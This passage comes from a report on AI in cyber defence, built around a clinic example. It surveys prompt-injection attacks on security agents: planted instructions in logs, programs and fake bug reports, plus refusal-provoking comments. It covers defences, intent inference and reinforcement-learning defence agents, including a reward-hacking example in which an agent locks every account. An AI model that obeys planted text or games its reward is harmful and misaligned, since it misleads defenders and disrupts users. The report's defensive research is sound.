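AI Now repeated the attack "numerous times" but gave no success rate. The attack works only if users have switched on a mode that lets the agent approve its own commands. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known criminal use. It also described a related attack in which the security company Tenet planted fake bug reports in an error-tracking service and tricked coding agents 85 per cent of the time. An error tracker is similar to a log collector because both store text from outsiders for somebody else to act on.

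### Warnings and filters

Warning the model is the easiest remedy, and it helps but leaves a large risk. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat a file's contents as unverified claims, the share of malware it called harmless fell from 83 to 43 per cent. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) planted instructions for an unsafe action in 20 harmless programs. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases. Presenting the programs' text strictly as data reduced that to 15 of 40.

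Defenders often place filters outside the model because a model struggles to follow instructions and look for forged ones at the same time, according to *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In tests summarised by Santos-Grueiro on programs with planted instructions, such filters detected all 20 attacks in text extracted directly from the programs but only 15 of 24 in reconstructed code. Attackers who adapted their text evaded a trained filter in 13 of 20 cases. Filters are still worth having against copied comments like those in FRUITSHELL.

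### Keeping track of who wrote what

Provenance labels record where each piece of evidence came from. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the fields written by a cloud provider's systems from those supplied by the client, then shortening and marking the client's fields before they reach the model. At the clinic, the time and source of a request to the booking page could count as evidence, but the user agent, which the client supplies, would show only that somebody sent those words. Choi and colleagues similarly want ordinary software to check a file's digital signature, so that the model receives a verified fact instead of an unverified claim in the file.

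Labels can also prevent one forgery from looking like several independent pieces of evidence. Santos-Grueiro gave models the output of three analysis tools that had all extracted material from the same planted source. The material made a harmless program appear to have a dangerous ability. This kind of false alarm would help the clinic's extortionist. A rule that counted supporting records accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. When the rule counted records with a shared origin only once, it rejected all 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones.

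This rule works only if the software has recorded the shared origin and the rule also controls the final report. The models' free text repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, even though the rule had rejected it, so Santos-Grueiro had ordinary software write the report from the rule's decisions alone. A clinic would have the same problem if it checked the model's structured findings but emailed the technician the model's unchecked summary.

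### Separating the reader from the controls

The clinic could also give no tools to the model that reads hostile text. The model would fill in a short form with fixed fields, such as the machine, the suspected attack and a confidence score, and a separate program would decide what to do. An intruder could then influence the form's contents but could not pass a command through it.

Santos-Grueiro tested a related design in which software outside the model checked each proposed action against fixed rules. It blocked all 15 unsafe actions that the models still proposed when the planted text was presented as data, and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. In a later test on 16 other programs, the same two models never proposed the planted action, so the software had nothing to block. The programs were small and artificial, but the check has a considerable advantage over warnings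 because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Neither design prevents the model from reaching a false verdict. The clinic's rules permit the defender to isolate a desktop, so a deceived model can request that, and the program checking the request will approve it. Limiting which machines the defender may isolate can reduce the damage.

The AI Now Institute goes much further. It argues that nobody can fix the problem within the model, and advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code, reach critical systems or inform security decisions. Friendly Fire supports the advice about running code. The evidence is weaker for the advice about informing decisions, which would stop the clinic from using a language model even to summarise logs for the technician. Summaries can mislead, but the clinic can compare them with records the intruder did not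 write. AI Now argues that tired people approve things without checking them. That is a good reason not to rely on the technician to make the comparison, but it doesn't apply if software makes it.

One way to limit the harm is to let the model raise an alert but never cancel one. A forged note would then be useless to the thief, because the classifier's alert would stand whatever the language model concluded. But the clinic's detector produces about 1,000 false alerts a day, and dismissing them is probably the most useful thing the model could do. As a compromise, Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support a verdict that an alert is harmless. The clinic could accept the dismissal only if those fields came from its own equipment. For example, it could accept a maintenance record from a separate system as an explanation for the late-night login on desktop 47, but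 not a note in the login attempt itself.

### When the model refuses

BugsToday recommends escalating a file when the model refuses to analyse it, and never treating the refusal as approval. Choi and colleagues scored an abstention as closer to "harmless" than to "suspicious", because it doesn't prompt an analyst to act immediately. A defender that isolates a machine only after a "malicious" verdict would do nothing after a refusal, which is presumably what GuardBreaker's author wanted.

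However, ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. If an intruder emails the clinic 60 files that provoke refusals, and the technician spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take ten hours. For most attachments, the clinic could have software quarantine the file automatically and let the recipient ask for its release. It could also remove comments from scripts before the model reads them. This would defeat GuardBreaker without changing what the scripts do, because computers ignore comments when they run a script. Quarantining a log entry would not stop the intruder who caused it, so when the model refuses to read one, the defender should use the classifier's score and records from other equipment.

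## Inferring an attacker's intentions from behaviour

A defender with reliable evidence of an intrusion still has to infer the intruder's intent. "Intent" can mean anything from the purpose of one command to a government's reasons for spying, and a defender needs to know only some of this to choose a response.

### What the defender needs to know

An intruder has just deleted the clinic's backups of its patient records. The clinic could ask about five things.

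| Level | Question | Answer in this case | What it helps the clinic decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What did the intruder do? | Deleted last night's backup | What to stop or undo |
| Tactic | What was that step for? | Preventing recovery | Which related steps to look for |
| Goal | What outcome does the intruder want? | A clinic that cannot work until it pays | What to protect next |
| Motive | Why does the intruder want it? | Money | Whether to expect a demand |
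| Identity | Who is the intruder? | A particular gang | Whom to tell, and whether the gang keeps its promises |

The defender needs to infer an intruder's goal only when different goals call for different responses. If an intruder is deleting backups, the defender should cut off their access to the backup server whatever their reason. Isolating the records server may be worth the disruption to the on-call doctor if the intruder is about to encrypt the records, but it would do more harm than the intrusion if they only want to run programs on the clinic's computers. The defender can usually investigate motive and identity later, although news that a gang is attacking clinics should affect its estimate of the goal.

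### Bayes' rule at the clinic

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal after new evidence:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence).

P(goal) is the prior, the probability before the evidence arrived. P(evidence | goal) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the intruder has that goal. P(evidence) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the goals.

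Suppose the defender has ruled out innocent maintenance and is considering whether the attacker's aim is espionage, extortion or theft of computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of deleting backups | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Extortion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.97 |
| Theft of computing power | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

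The deletion raises extortion from 0.5 to about 0.97. However, this assumes that spies behave like spies. If a spy imitates an extortionist one time in five, the likelihood of deletion under espionage becomes

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.136.

The probability of extortion then reaches only 0.300 / (0.0408 + 0.300 + 0.002) ≈ 0.88, and that of espionage stays at about 0.12. The clinic should protect its backups in either case, but with a 12 per cent chance of espionage, it should also check whether anyone has copied patient files.

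More evidence of the same kind hardly helps, because a spy who deletes backups to look like an extortionist can also leave a ransom note. If imitators forge every sign perfectly, the defender can rule out the other spies but not the imitators, who had a prior probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability of extortion therefore cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.06) ≈ 0.89. A defender that treated each forged sign as independent evidence would wrongly become almost certain of extortion.

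The result also depends on the prior. If the clinic treats a government minister, the prior might be 0.8 for espionage, 0.15 for extortion and 0.05 for stealing computing power. The deletion would still make extortion the most likely goal without imitation, at about 0.85, but espionage would be more likely with imitation, at about 0.55.

The arithmetic is easy, but the defender needs a source for the likelihoods and a way to recognise the actions. The main methods differ in how they provide these.

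| Method | Input | Main assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-Intent Framework | Intrusion alerts | Someone can match each alert to a category | The immediate purpose of each action |
| Hidden Markov model | A sequence of alerts | The next phase depends only on the current one | A probability for each phase of the attack |
| Goal recognition | Actions and a map of possible attacks | Attackers prefer cheap routes | A probability for each goal on a list |
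| Interactive POMDP | An intruder's reactions to decoys | The intruder is one of a few known types | A probability for each type, and the defender's next move |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A sequence of actions | Actions reflect what the attacker values | A weight for each preference |
| Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Actions as they happen | Both sides can see the network and each other's moves | A defence that adapts to the attacker's likely goal |

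### From alerts to tactics

An intrusion alert usually describes a suspicious event, such as repeated failed logins, without giving its purpose. *Cyberattack Action-Intent-Framework for Mapping Intrusion Observables* (Moskal and Yang, 2020) proposes categories for labelling alerts with that purpose. The framework has 11 broad states for what an action achieves, and narrower ones for how it does so. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has separate techniques for gaining administrator rights on Linux and on Windows, but the framework merges them because the intruder has the same goal on both and only the method depends on the machine.

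The clinic's three suspects fall into different categories. Copying records counts as disclosure, encrypting them as distortion, and hijacking computing power as disruption. But an alert in one of these categories may arrive after the harm has started, and all three suspects share the earlier steps, such as scanning the network and gaining administrator rights. Moskal and Yang also warn that alerts alone may never be enough to identify some intentions, such as keeping a foothold or evading the defences. Their framework defines the categories, but they left the software that would sort alerts into them to later work.

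A hidden Markov model uses the order of the alerts. It treats the phase of the attack as a hidden state that changes over time and makes some alerts likelier than others. After each alert, the defender calculates

new P(phase) ∝ P(alert | phase) × Σ P(phase | previous phase) × old P(previous phase),

where the sum runs over the possible previous phases.

For example, the defender might be 90 per cent sure that an intruder is still exploring the network and 10 per cent sure that the intruder is preparing to encrypt it. In any ten minutes, an exploring intruder has a 20 per cent chance of starting to prepare, and nobody goes back. Before the next alert, the probability of preparation is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Then a program stops the records database, which happens in 70 per cent of ten-minute periods during preparation but only 10 per cent during exploration. The probability rises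 to

(0.28 × 0.7) / (0.28 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73.

*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) cites earlier research that used models to estimate how far an attack has progressed from system logs and sensor alerts. An engineer could also estimate the attacker's goal by building one model for each possible goal and comparing how well they explain the same alerts. But an intruder's next step often depends on what they found hours earlier, which a model that considers only the current phase ignores.

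Language models can take more context into account. Hans, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, tested one on a two-day exercise in which security professionals attacked a simulated company network. Its input was logs from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system. Encryption hid the contents of the traffic, so the logs mostly recorded details such as connection durations and packet counts. The model grouped the log entries into actions by deciding whether each new entry continued the current action or began another. It then looked up descriptions in ATT&CK and matched each action to likely techniques.

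Hans and colleagues compared the results with tactics that a language model had extracted from notes the attackers kept during the exercise. The tactics that the log-based system reported were usually in the notes too, but the system missed many others. It detected more than 90 per cent of the early phases that were visible from outside, but far fewer of the later phases and those that took place inside a machine. The notes were an imperfect standard because they often omitted routine data gathering, apparently because the attackers thought it too trivial to write down.

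These results are of limited use for inferring an intruder's goals, because almost every intruder scans the network. Stolen data leaving the network would be a better indication of intent, but the logs gave weaker evidence of that than of scanning. A newer language model might help a little, but it couldn't use data that the sensor didn't record. The clinic would probably gain more by adding logs from the machines themselves.

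### Inferring a goal from the cost of reaching it

Goal recognition starts from the idea that people avoid needless effort. If someone walks past the station and towards the airport, they probably aren't catching a train. An attack graph is the network equivalent of a street map, showing the steps an intruder could take and what each one makes possible.

Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, describe the standard calculation. For each goal g, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions o and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

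P(o | g) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β expresses how efficient the attacker is likely to be. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals.

Suppose the clinic's intruder enters the backup server. An extortionist could finish in five steps through that server or eight without it, so Δ is −3. A spy would need seven steps through it or four without it, so Δ is 3. With β = 1, the likelihood of the intruder entering the server is about 0.95 if the goal is extortion and 0.05 if it is espionage. If the two goals were equally probable before, the probability of extortion is now about 0.95.

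Maynard and colleagues compared this method with neural networks on several artificial problems, including an intrusion problem with ten machines, six goals and nine types of action. On this and three other planning problems, the network was almost always more accurate. It took about a minute to train and a millisecond to make a prediction, whereas the planner took minutes and sometimes hours. Other planning methods designed for attack graphs are much faster than this planner.

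The network's advantage came partly from the artificial data. Maynard and colleagues think the program that generated the examples tended to follow particular routes to each goal, and the network learned these habits. They argue that learning habits would also be useful in practice, because real people have them too. That seems right, but the network trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with known goals for each problem, and the clinic has far fewer past intrusions to learn from.

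Missing evidence also makes an attacker's intentions harder to infer. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a method that predicts targets by matching alerts to a path through an attack graph. The method relies on the detector to catch every step of the attack, and false alarms can make its predictions wrong. The clinic's thousand false alerts a day would give many paths some apparent support.

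Eze and colleagues tried to infer an intruder's target after the defender had lost track of the intruder. In their simulated industrial complex, the defender knew where the intruder had entered and how long ago. The method ranked possible targets by strategic value, how well connected they were and how quickly an intruder could reach them. It ranked the correct target first in one of five scenarios and among the top three in four of the five. Ranking by value alone did equally well, so information about the intruder's movements did not improve accuracy. On a real network of household devices, about 90 per cent of devices connected through one gateway, and the method picked the gateway every time. The researchers had to supply the target to test the rest of their system.

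Simple rankings like this are still a useful baseline. Before buying software to infer attackers' goals, the clinic could ask whether the software does better than a list that puts the records server first.

### Learning an intruder's goal with decoys

A defender can also make an intruder reveal more. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) presents a defender for a honeypot, a decoy machine that holds nothing of value. The defender uses a form of partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions without seeing the whole situation. The interactive version also models the other side, so the defender can estimate what the attacker wants and believes about the machine, then work out how each decoy might change those beliefs.

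The attacker was one of three types: a thief looking for private data, a saboteur who wanted to alter critical data, or an intruder seeking a permanent foothold. The defender did not know which type it faced. It could plant false files, add a known vulnerability or mislead the attacker about the privileges it held. After each move, the defender updated the probability it gave to each type.

In 30 simulated trials, the adaptive defender kept attackers engaged for an average of 5.90 steps. The average was 4.30 steps for a defender that only watched. It was 3.26 for one that set out every decoy at the start, because attackers left when they found data they did not expect. The adaptive defender often identified the attacker's type within six steps. On a real machine, where the logs left more uncertainty, it came close to certainty about the type but never reached it.

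Repeated searches for data ruled out the intruder seeking a foothold, but the defender could not tell the thief from the saboteur until the intruder stole or altered data. The defender can safely wait for that step on a honeypot, but on the clinic's records server it would learn the intruder's goal just as the harm occurred.

The test also favoured the defender, because Shinde and colleagues programmed each attacker to follow the best strategy for its type and the defender had the list of types. When attackers assigned a 10 per cent probability to decoys being present, they often left quickly.

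### Inferring preferences from past attacks

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. Shinde and Doshi used it to look for an attacker's preferences, on the theory that these change more slowly than the attacker's tools. They modelled the reward for taking action a in situation s as

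R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w₆φ₆(s, a).

Each φ is 1 if the action has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight the attacker seems to give that feature. The six features were discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration.

The data came from six attacks that professional testers carried out for DARPA. Software linked related events in each machine's logs, such as a program downloading a file and then running it. It matched patterns of events to actions based on ATT&CK, which reduced one attack with 469,094 recorded connections to a sequence of 17 actions. Two learning methods then estimated the weights.

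Nobody had recorded the attackers' real preferences, so Shinde and Doshi checked whether the two methods ranked the features similarly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, though the lowest result was not statistically significant. The inferred preferences also matched the testers' reports of what had happened.

This agreement shows that the methods extract similar patterns from the logs, but the patterns may not be preferences. Shinde and Doshi counted contact with the attacker's control server as a sign of attributability. All six attackers made contact, so all six appeared to value being identifiable, but they more likely needed the server to run the attack. Another attacker failed to gain administrator rights and so appeared, under this method, not to value impact, although failure usually reflects ability or luck more than preference.

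Shinde and Doshi hope that attackers' preferences could serve as a signature for identifying them. To test this, researchers would need to check whether the same people's preferences stay similar across several attacks while their tools change. Until someone does that, the method is better suited to describing an attack afterwards than to choosing a response during one.

### When the attacker knows someone is watching

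Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person under observation acts naturally. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who knows that the defender is trying to infer a goal. They modelled the attack as a game in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. The attacker's reward depends on a hidden parameter, θ, which represents the goal. The defender begins with probabilities for the possible values of θ, and each action changes them by Bayes' rule:

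new P(θ) ∝ P(action | situation, θ) × old P(θ).

To use this rule directly, the defender would have to know how an attacker with each goal behaves. But a clever attacker chooses that behaviour partly to mislead the defender. Zhang and colleagues avoided this circularity by solving a related game, which gives the defender a strategy for responding to the attacker's actions without knowing the attacker's strategy in advance.

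They illustrate the benefit of learning with a thief who robs either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights, and a guard who can watch only one of them at a time. The thief values a theft from the museum at 2/3 and one from the gallery at 1/3, and expects half as much if the guard is there. Old records wrongly suggest that the thief prefers the gallery. A guard who trusts the records waits at the gallery on both nights, and the thief gains 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 at the museum. A guard who ignores the records chooses at random on the first night, when the thief visits the museum and expects to gain 1/2. The guard learns from this visit and waits at the museum on the second night, which limits the thief to 1/3, for a total of 5/6.

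The thief could do better by bluffing. Visiting the gallery on the first night would earn an average of 1/4, but a guard who assumed that visit showed the thief's true preference would wait there on the second night. The thief could then take 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. So a guard who learns from the thief's actions has to allow for deception.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on intrusion response, using 20 random attack graphs of each size from six to ten nodes. At each stage the attacker chose which weaknesses to exploit while the defender chose which to block, and an unblocked exploit worked 80 per cent of the time. The attacker had ten possible goals. On average, the attacker earned less against a defender using the method than against one that had inferred a goal from past attacks and stuck to it.

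This result is good evidence for updating beliefs during an attack, but the rival defender was fairly easy to beat because its inferred goal was generally wrong. Both sides could also see the state of the network and each other's previous moves. A real defender misses some of the attacker's moves, and the clinic's 200 machines allow far more situations than the 64 in the largest test.

Zhang and colleagues think their defender did well because an attacker can deceive for only so long before having to pursue the real goal. This gives the defender an advantage when the goal takes many steps, such as encrypting 200 machines, but little advantage when the spy needs only one file. Similarly, the guard in the museum example benefits from learning only because there is a second night.

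### Shared routes and scarce examples

Different goals often require the same actions for much of an attack. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measured this overlap as the most steps a person can take on an efficient route before their goal becomes clear. In their example, a passenger walking through an airport to either domestic or international flights can take four steps before having to turn, so an observer may not know which until then. One well-placed barrier reduces this to zero without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

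The clinic could change its network in a similar way. At present, a spy and an extortionist might both take the same four steps: take over desktop 47, scan the network, steal an administrator's password and enter the records server. If the backups required a different password and a separate route, an extortionist who wanted to destroy them would have to leave the shared path earlier. This would also make the backups harder to reach, so it is worth doing even if the defender infers nothing from it. Keren and colleagues assumed that the observer sees every action and that people take the shortest route, but an extortionist could still visit the records server first.

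Scarce data make it hard to check the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Suppose the clinic's vendor has records of ten espionage cases, none with deleted backups. That fits the estimate of 0.02, but if the true likelihood were 0.136, the chance of seeing no deletions in ten cases would still be 0.864¹⁰, or about 23 per cent, so ten cases are too few to tell whether spies imitate extortionists. The sample may also be biased, since investigators may have recorded successful imitations as extortion.

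A list of goals can also be incomplete. Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a goal that is missing from the list, so a system whose list omits revenge would probably misclassify a former employee who deletes backups out of spite as an extortionist. Engineers can include an "other" category, but they have to guess how attackers in it behave.

### False flags

A false flag is evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work or to disguise its goal. Attackers can also use real damage as a distraction. In Moskal and Yang's example, an intruder disrupts some machines to draw attention away from the theft of customer data.

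False flags are a problem because many clues are much easier to fake than to check. Anyone can write a ransom note in a minute, copy another group's malware or work during another country's office hours. The defender should give more weight to actions that would be difficult or damaging for an impostor. By deleting the backups, the clinic's spy might lose the quiet access needed to return after the minister's next appointment, so a spy would be more likely to delete them when leaving for good. Once the backups are gone, the spy loses almost nothing more by leaving a ransom note.

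The clinic can also favour responses that work even if the inference is wrong. Blocking large outbound transfers would hinder both a spy and an extortionist who steals data before encrypting it. Closing the investigation because the attack looks like ransomware would help any spy who had planted the ransom note.

### Attacks run by AI

Most of these methods rely on assumptions about human behaviour that may not hold for AI agents. Hans and colleagues hope to infer traits such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but their experiment scored only tactics, and all the attackers were people. An AI agent may show different biases, or biases that reveal more about its training than about the person using it.

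Goal recognition also relies on attackers avoiding wasted effort, but an AI-assisted attacker loses very little when an attempt fails. An engineer can represent such an attacker with a lower β. If β falls from 1 to 0.1 in the backup-server example, the probability of extortion drops from 0.95 to 0.57, so the same visit barely distinguishes the two goals. An operator who asks an agent only to find a way in, as in the attack in Argentina, may not have chosen a goal yet.

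Preferences may also become a poor guide to an attacker's identity. If a spy and an extortionist rent the same agent, a method like Shinde and Doshi's might identify the software instead of the person using it.

AI agents could help solve the shortage of examples. Researchers can run a publicly available AI attack framework against a copy of a network thousands of times, giving it a different goal each time. They would then know every attack's true goal, which they almost never know for real attacks. A neural network could learn the framework's patterns of behaviour, as Maynard and colleagues' network learned those of their example generator. The network would work best against attackers who use the framework unchanged. Researchers would have to repeat the runs as new models came out, and include some in which the operator told the agent to disguise its goal.

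## Learning which response to choose

After estimating what an intruder wants, a defence system must still choose a response, such as isolating desktop 47 or waiting for better evidence. Engineers can write rules for this choice by hand, but much of the research instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to make it.

### Defence as a decision problem

Before training an agent, engineers have to state its task mathematically. They usually use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the kind of model used in the honeypot experiment with three types of attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by seven parts.

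| Part | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | The true condition of all 200 machines, including which ones an intruder controls |
| A | Actions | Isolate a desktop, disable an account, wait |
| P | Transition probabilities | How likely the intruder is to reach the records server in the next minute if the defender waits |
| R | Reward | Minus 1 for each hour a healthy machine spends in isolation, minus 1,000 for losing the records |
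| Ω | Observations | Everything the defender might see, such as an alert from desktop 47 |
| O | Observation probabilities | How likely that alert is if desktop 47 is infected, and how likely if it is clean |
| γ | Discount factor | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 |

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor matters a great deal when an attack is slow. Suppose each step lasts a minute and an intruder will do 10 points of damage in an hour. With γ = 0.99, that damage counts as about 5.5 points now. With γ = 0.9 it counts as less than 0.02, so the agent would have almost no reason to prevent it.

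The model assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The defender's observations rarely have this property. Desktop 47 may look quiet because it is clean, or because the intruder stole a password from it three hours ago and moved on. Engineers can partly fix this by giving the agent several recent observations instead of only the latest, or by using a neural network with memory.

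### The CAGE 2 test network

One of the most popular test networks comes from the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for defensive agents that run on a simulator called CybORG. The network in the second contest, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three subnets, or sections. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three plus the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has three ordinary hosts and a critical server. The attacker starts with a permanent foothold on one user machine and has to pass through the enterprise subnet to reach the server.

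At each step the defender sees 52 bits, four for each machine. These record whether the attacker seems to have scanned or exploited the machine and what level of access the attacker has. The defender can analyse a machine more closely or place a decoy service on it. It can also try to remove an intruder, which works only if the intruder has not gained administrator rights, or restore the machine to a known good state, which interrupts anyone using it. The defender has 145 possible actions, counting each kind of decoy and each target separately.

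The score consists of penalties, so the best possible score is zero. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for each compromised user machine and 1 point for each compromised enterprise machine or critical server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine and 10 points each time an attacker disrupts the critical server. Two scripted attackers test the defender. B-line knows the network layout in advance and heads straight for the critical server, while Meander explores and tries to take over the whole network on the way.

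### One step of training

Suppose the agent observes that the attacker has exploited an enterprise machine. Its policy gives restoring that machine a probability of 0.30. A second neural network, called the critic, predicts that the agent will score −5 from this point on. The agent restores the machine and loses 1 point. The critic looks at the new observation and now predicts a future score of −2. The agent compares this outcome with the earlier prediction:

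advantage = r + γV(next) − V(now) = −1 + 0.99 × (−2) − (−5) = 2.02.

Restoring turned out about two points better than expected, so the training algorithm makes it more likely in similar situations. The algorithm also moves the critic's first prediction from −5 towards −2.98. Most experiments on CAGE 2 use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that prevents one lucky result from changing the policy too much. At PPO's usual setting, the agent gains nothing from raising the probability of restoring beyond 0.36 in one round of updates.

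In practice, PPO averages over many steps before each update, and a typical agent trains for 2.5 million steps. At one step a minute on a real network, this training would take nearly five years, which is another reason to train in a simulator.

### Attackers the agent has not met

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that won the first CAGE contest, on a similar network with 13 machines. The team trained one specialist agent against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a controller to choose between the specialists at every step. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a fast version of CAGE 2, but with a single agent trained against both attackers instead of a controller. The scoring differs between the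 experiments, so the numbers are comparable only within each one.

| Training attacker | Contest winner's team: score against B-line | Against Meander | 2026 experiment: score against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line only | −10.8 | −61.1 | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander only | −38.5 | −7.1 | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −11.0 | −5.8 | −40.2 | −79.2 |

In both experiments, an agent trained only against B-line did more than five times as badly against Meander. The agent had overfitted, learning the behaviour of one script instead of how to defend the network.

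The controller fixed the problem for these two attackers. Its average score of −8 over 100 steps means that not every contest game had a disruption, but some could have. The scores therefore don't quite support Foley and colleagues' conclusion that, on average, the attacker never compromises the critical server. The controller also had a specialist ready for each attacker it met, so the test could not show how it would handle a third attacker.

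Training one agent against both scripts worked less well. When McFadden and colleagues tested their agents on a mixture of the two attackers, the agent trained on both scored −60.2 and the agent trained on B-line alone scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The mixed training prevented the worst failures but left the agent mediocre at defending against each script.

The attacker and defender take turns in the simulator, and changing who moves first can sharply reduce a policy's score. Agents trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first, although the attacker's skill had not changed. Agents trained to move second lost much less when the order was reversed, falling from −15.8 to −21.0. Real intruders don't take turns, and the AI-run attacks of late 2026 choose their own routes. A vendor's score against two attack scripts is therefore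 weak evidence of how a defender would perform at the clinic.

### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

Suppose the designers subtract a point whenever an intruder uses one of the clinic's accounts. An agent that locks every account each morning would never lose a point, but nobody could work. McFadden and colleagues use a policy of this kind to illustrate a reward that doesn't match the security task. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well by exploiting such a flaw.

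Less obvious errors come from the relative sizes of the penalties. The clinic's reward deducts at most 400 points for isolating all 200 machines for two hours, and 1,000 for losing the records. If nothing gentler would work, the agent therefore scores better on average by shutting down the whole clinic whenever it puts the chance of losing the records above 40 per cent. The designers may never have considered that trade.

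Most simulators for cyber defence use dense rewards, which combine many such penalties. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (February 2026) compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which add or subtract a point only in one or two situations. They used a fast version of CAGE 2 and a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, in which they linked 2 to 50 machines in a chain. They trained 25 agents for each combination of settings. Including preliminary work, this took about 1,478 processor-days.

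Agents with different reward functions can't be compared by the rewards they earn. Bates and colleagues instead counted the compromised machines at each step, including any that the defender cleaned before the step ended, which ordinary scoring leaves out.

| Reward | When points change | Average machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Average, CAGE 2 | Worst 5% of cases, CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
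| Sparse positive | +1 while the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive and negative | +1 while clean, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense | Many penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The worst outcome in Yawning Titan was the loss of every machine, and in CAGE 2 it was disruption of the critical server. Penalising the agent only for that outcome worked badly because the penalty becomes rarer as the agent improves, leaving it little to learn from. Rewarding the agent for a clean network works because each simulated attack begins with the network clean or nearly so, and the agent earns points from the start. An agent deployed on a network that an intruder had occupied for months might earn nothing.

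Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default and describe the resulting policies as less risky. The Yawning Titan results strongly support this, but the CAGE 2 results are more mixed. In CAGE 2, the average improved only slightly over the dense reward, and the worst cases were worse. Agents with the sparse positive reward also let the attacker disrupt the critical server 0.28 times per simulated attack, compared with 0.03 for the dense reward. But they kept the attacker out of the enterprise subnet far better, with 1.3 counts of administrator access there instead of 21.8. The clinic would have to decide which problem matters more. If the critical server held the patient records, a ninefold rise in disruptions would be hard to accept.

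Sparse rewards also didn't solve the problem of timing. With 50 machines and a random order of turns, even the best reward left an average of 18 machines compromised.

### Eleven common faults in the research

The experiments on unfamiliar attackers were part of a larger review by McFadden and colleagues. It covered papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses neural networks, to cybersecurity. From 1,603 papers, they selected 66 that were published between 2018 and 2025 and either appeared in leading venues or had many citations. Two reviewers checked each of the 66 for 11 faults.

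| Stage | Fault | Fully present | Fully or partly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Incomplete description of the decision problem | 6% | 59% |
| Modelling | Model does not match the security task | 26% | 35% |
| Modelling | Nothing done about what the agent cannot see | 30% | 61% |
| Training | Missing training settings | 32% | 68% |
| Training | No analysis of variation between training runs | 58% | 67% |
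| Training | No evidence that the policy had stopped changing | 42% | 71% |
| Evaluation | No good case for using reinforcement learning | 12% | 44% |
| Evaluation | Gains may come from the set-up and not the policy | 23% | 50% |
| Evaluation | Oversimplified test environment | 18% | 41% |
| Deployment | Assumptions that fail in practice | 15% | 29% |
| Deployment | No allowance for attackers or networks that change | 35% | 55% |

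Every paper had at least two of the faults, and the average was 5.8 when partial faults counted the same as complete ones. Counting only complete faults, the average was about three, which is still a lot for well-regarded papers. Only seven of the 66 papers dealt with autonomous network defence, so the percentages describe the wider field, including programs that disguise malware or search for software flaws.

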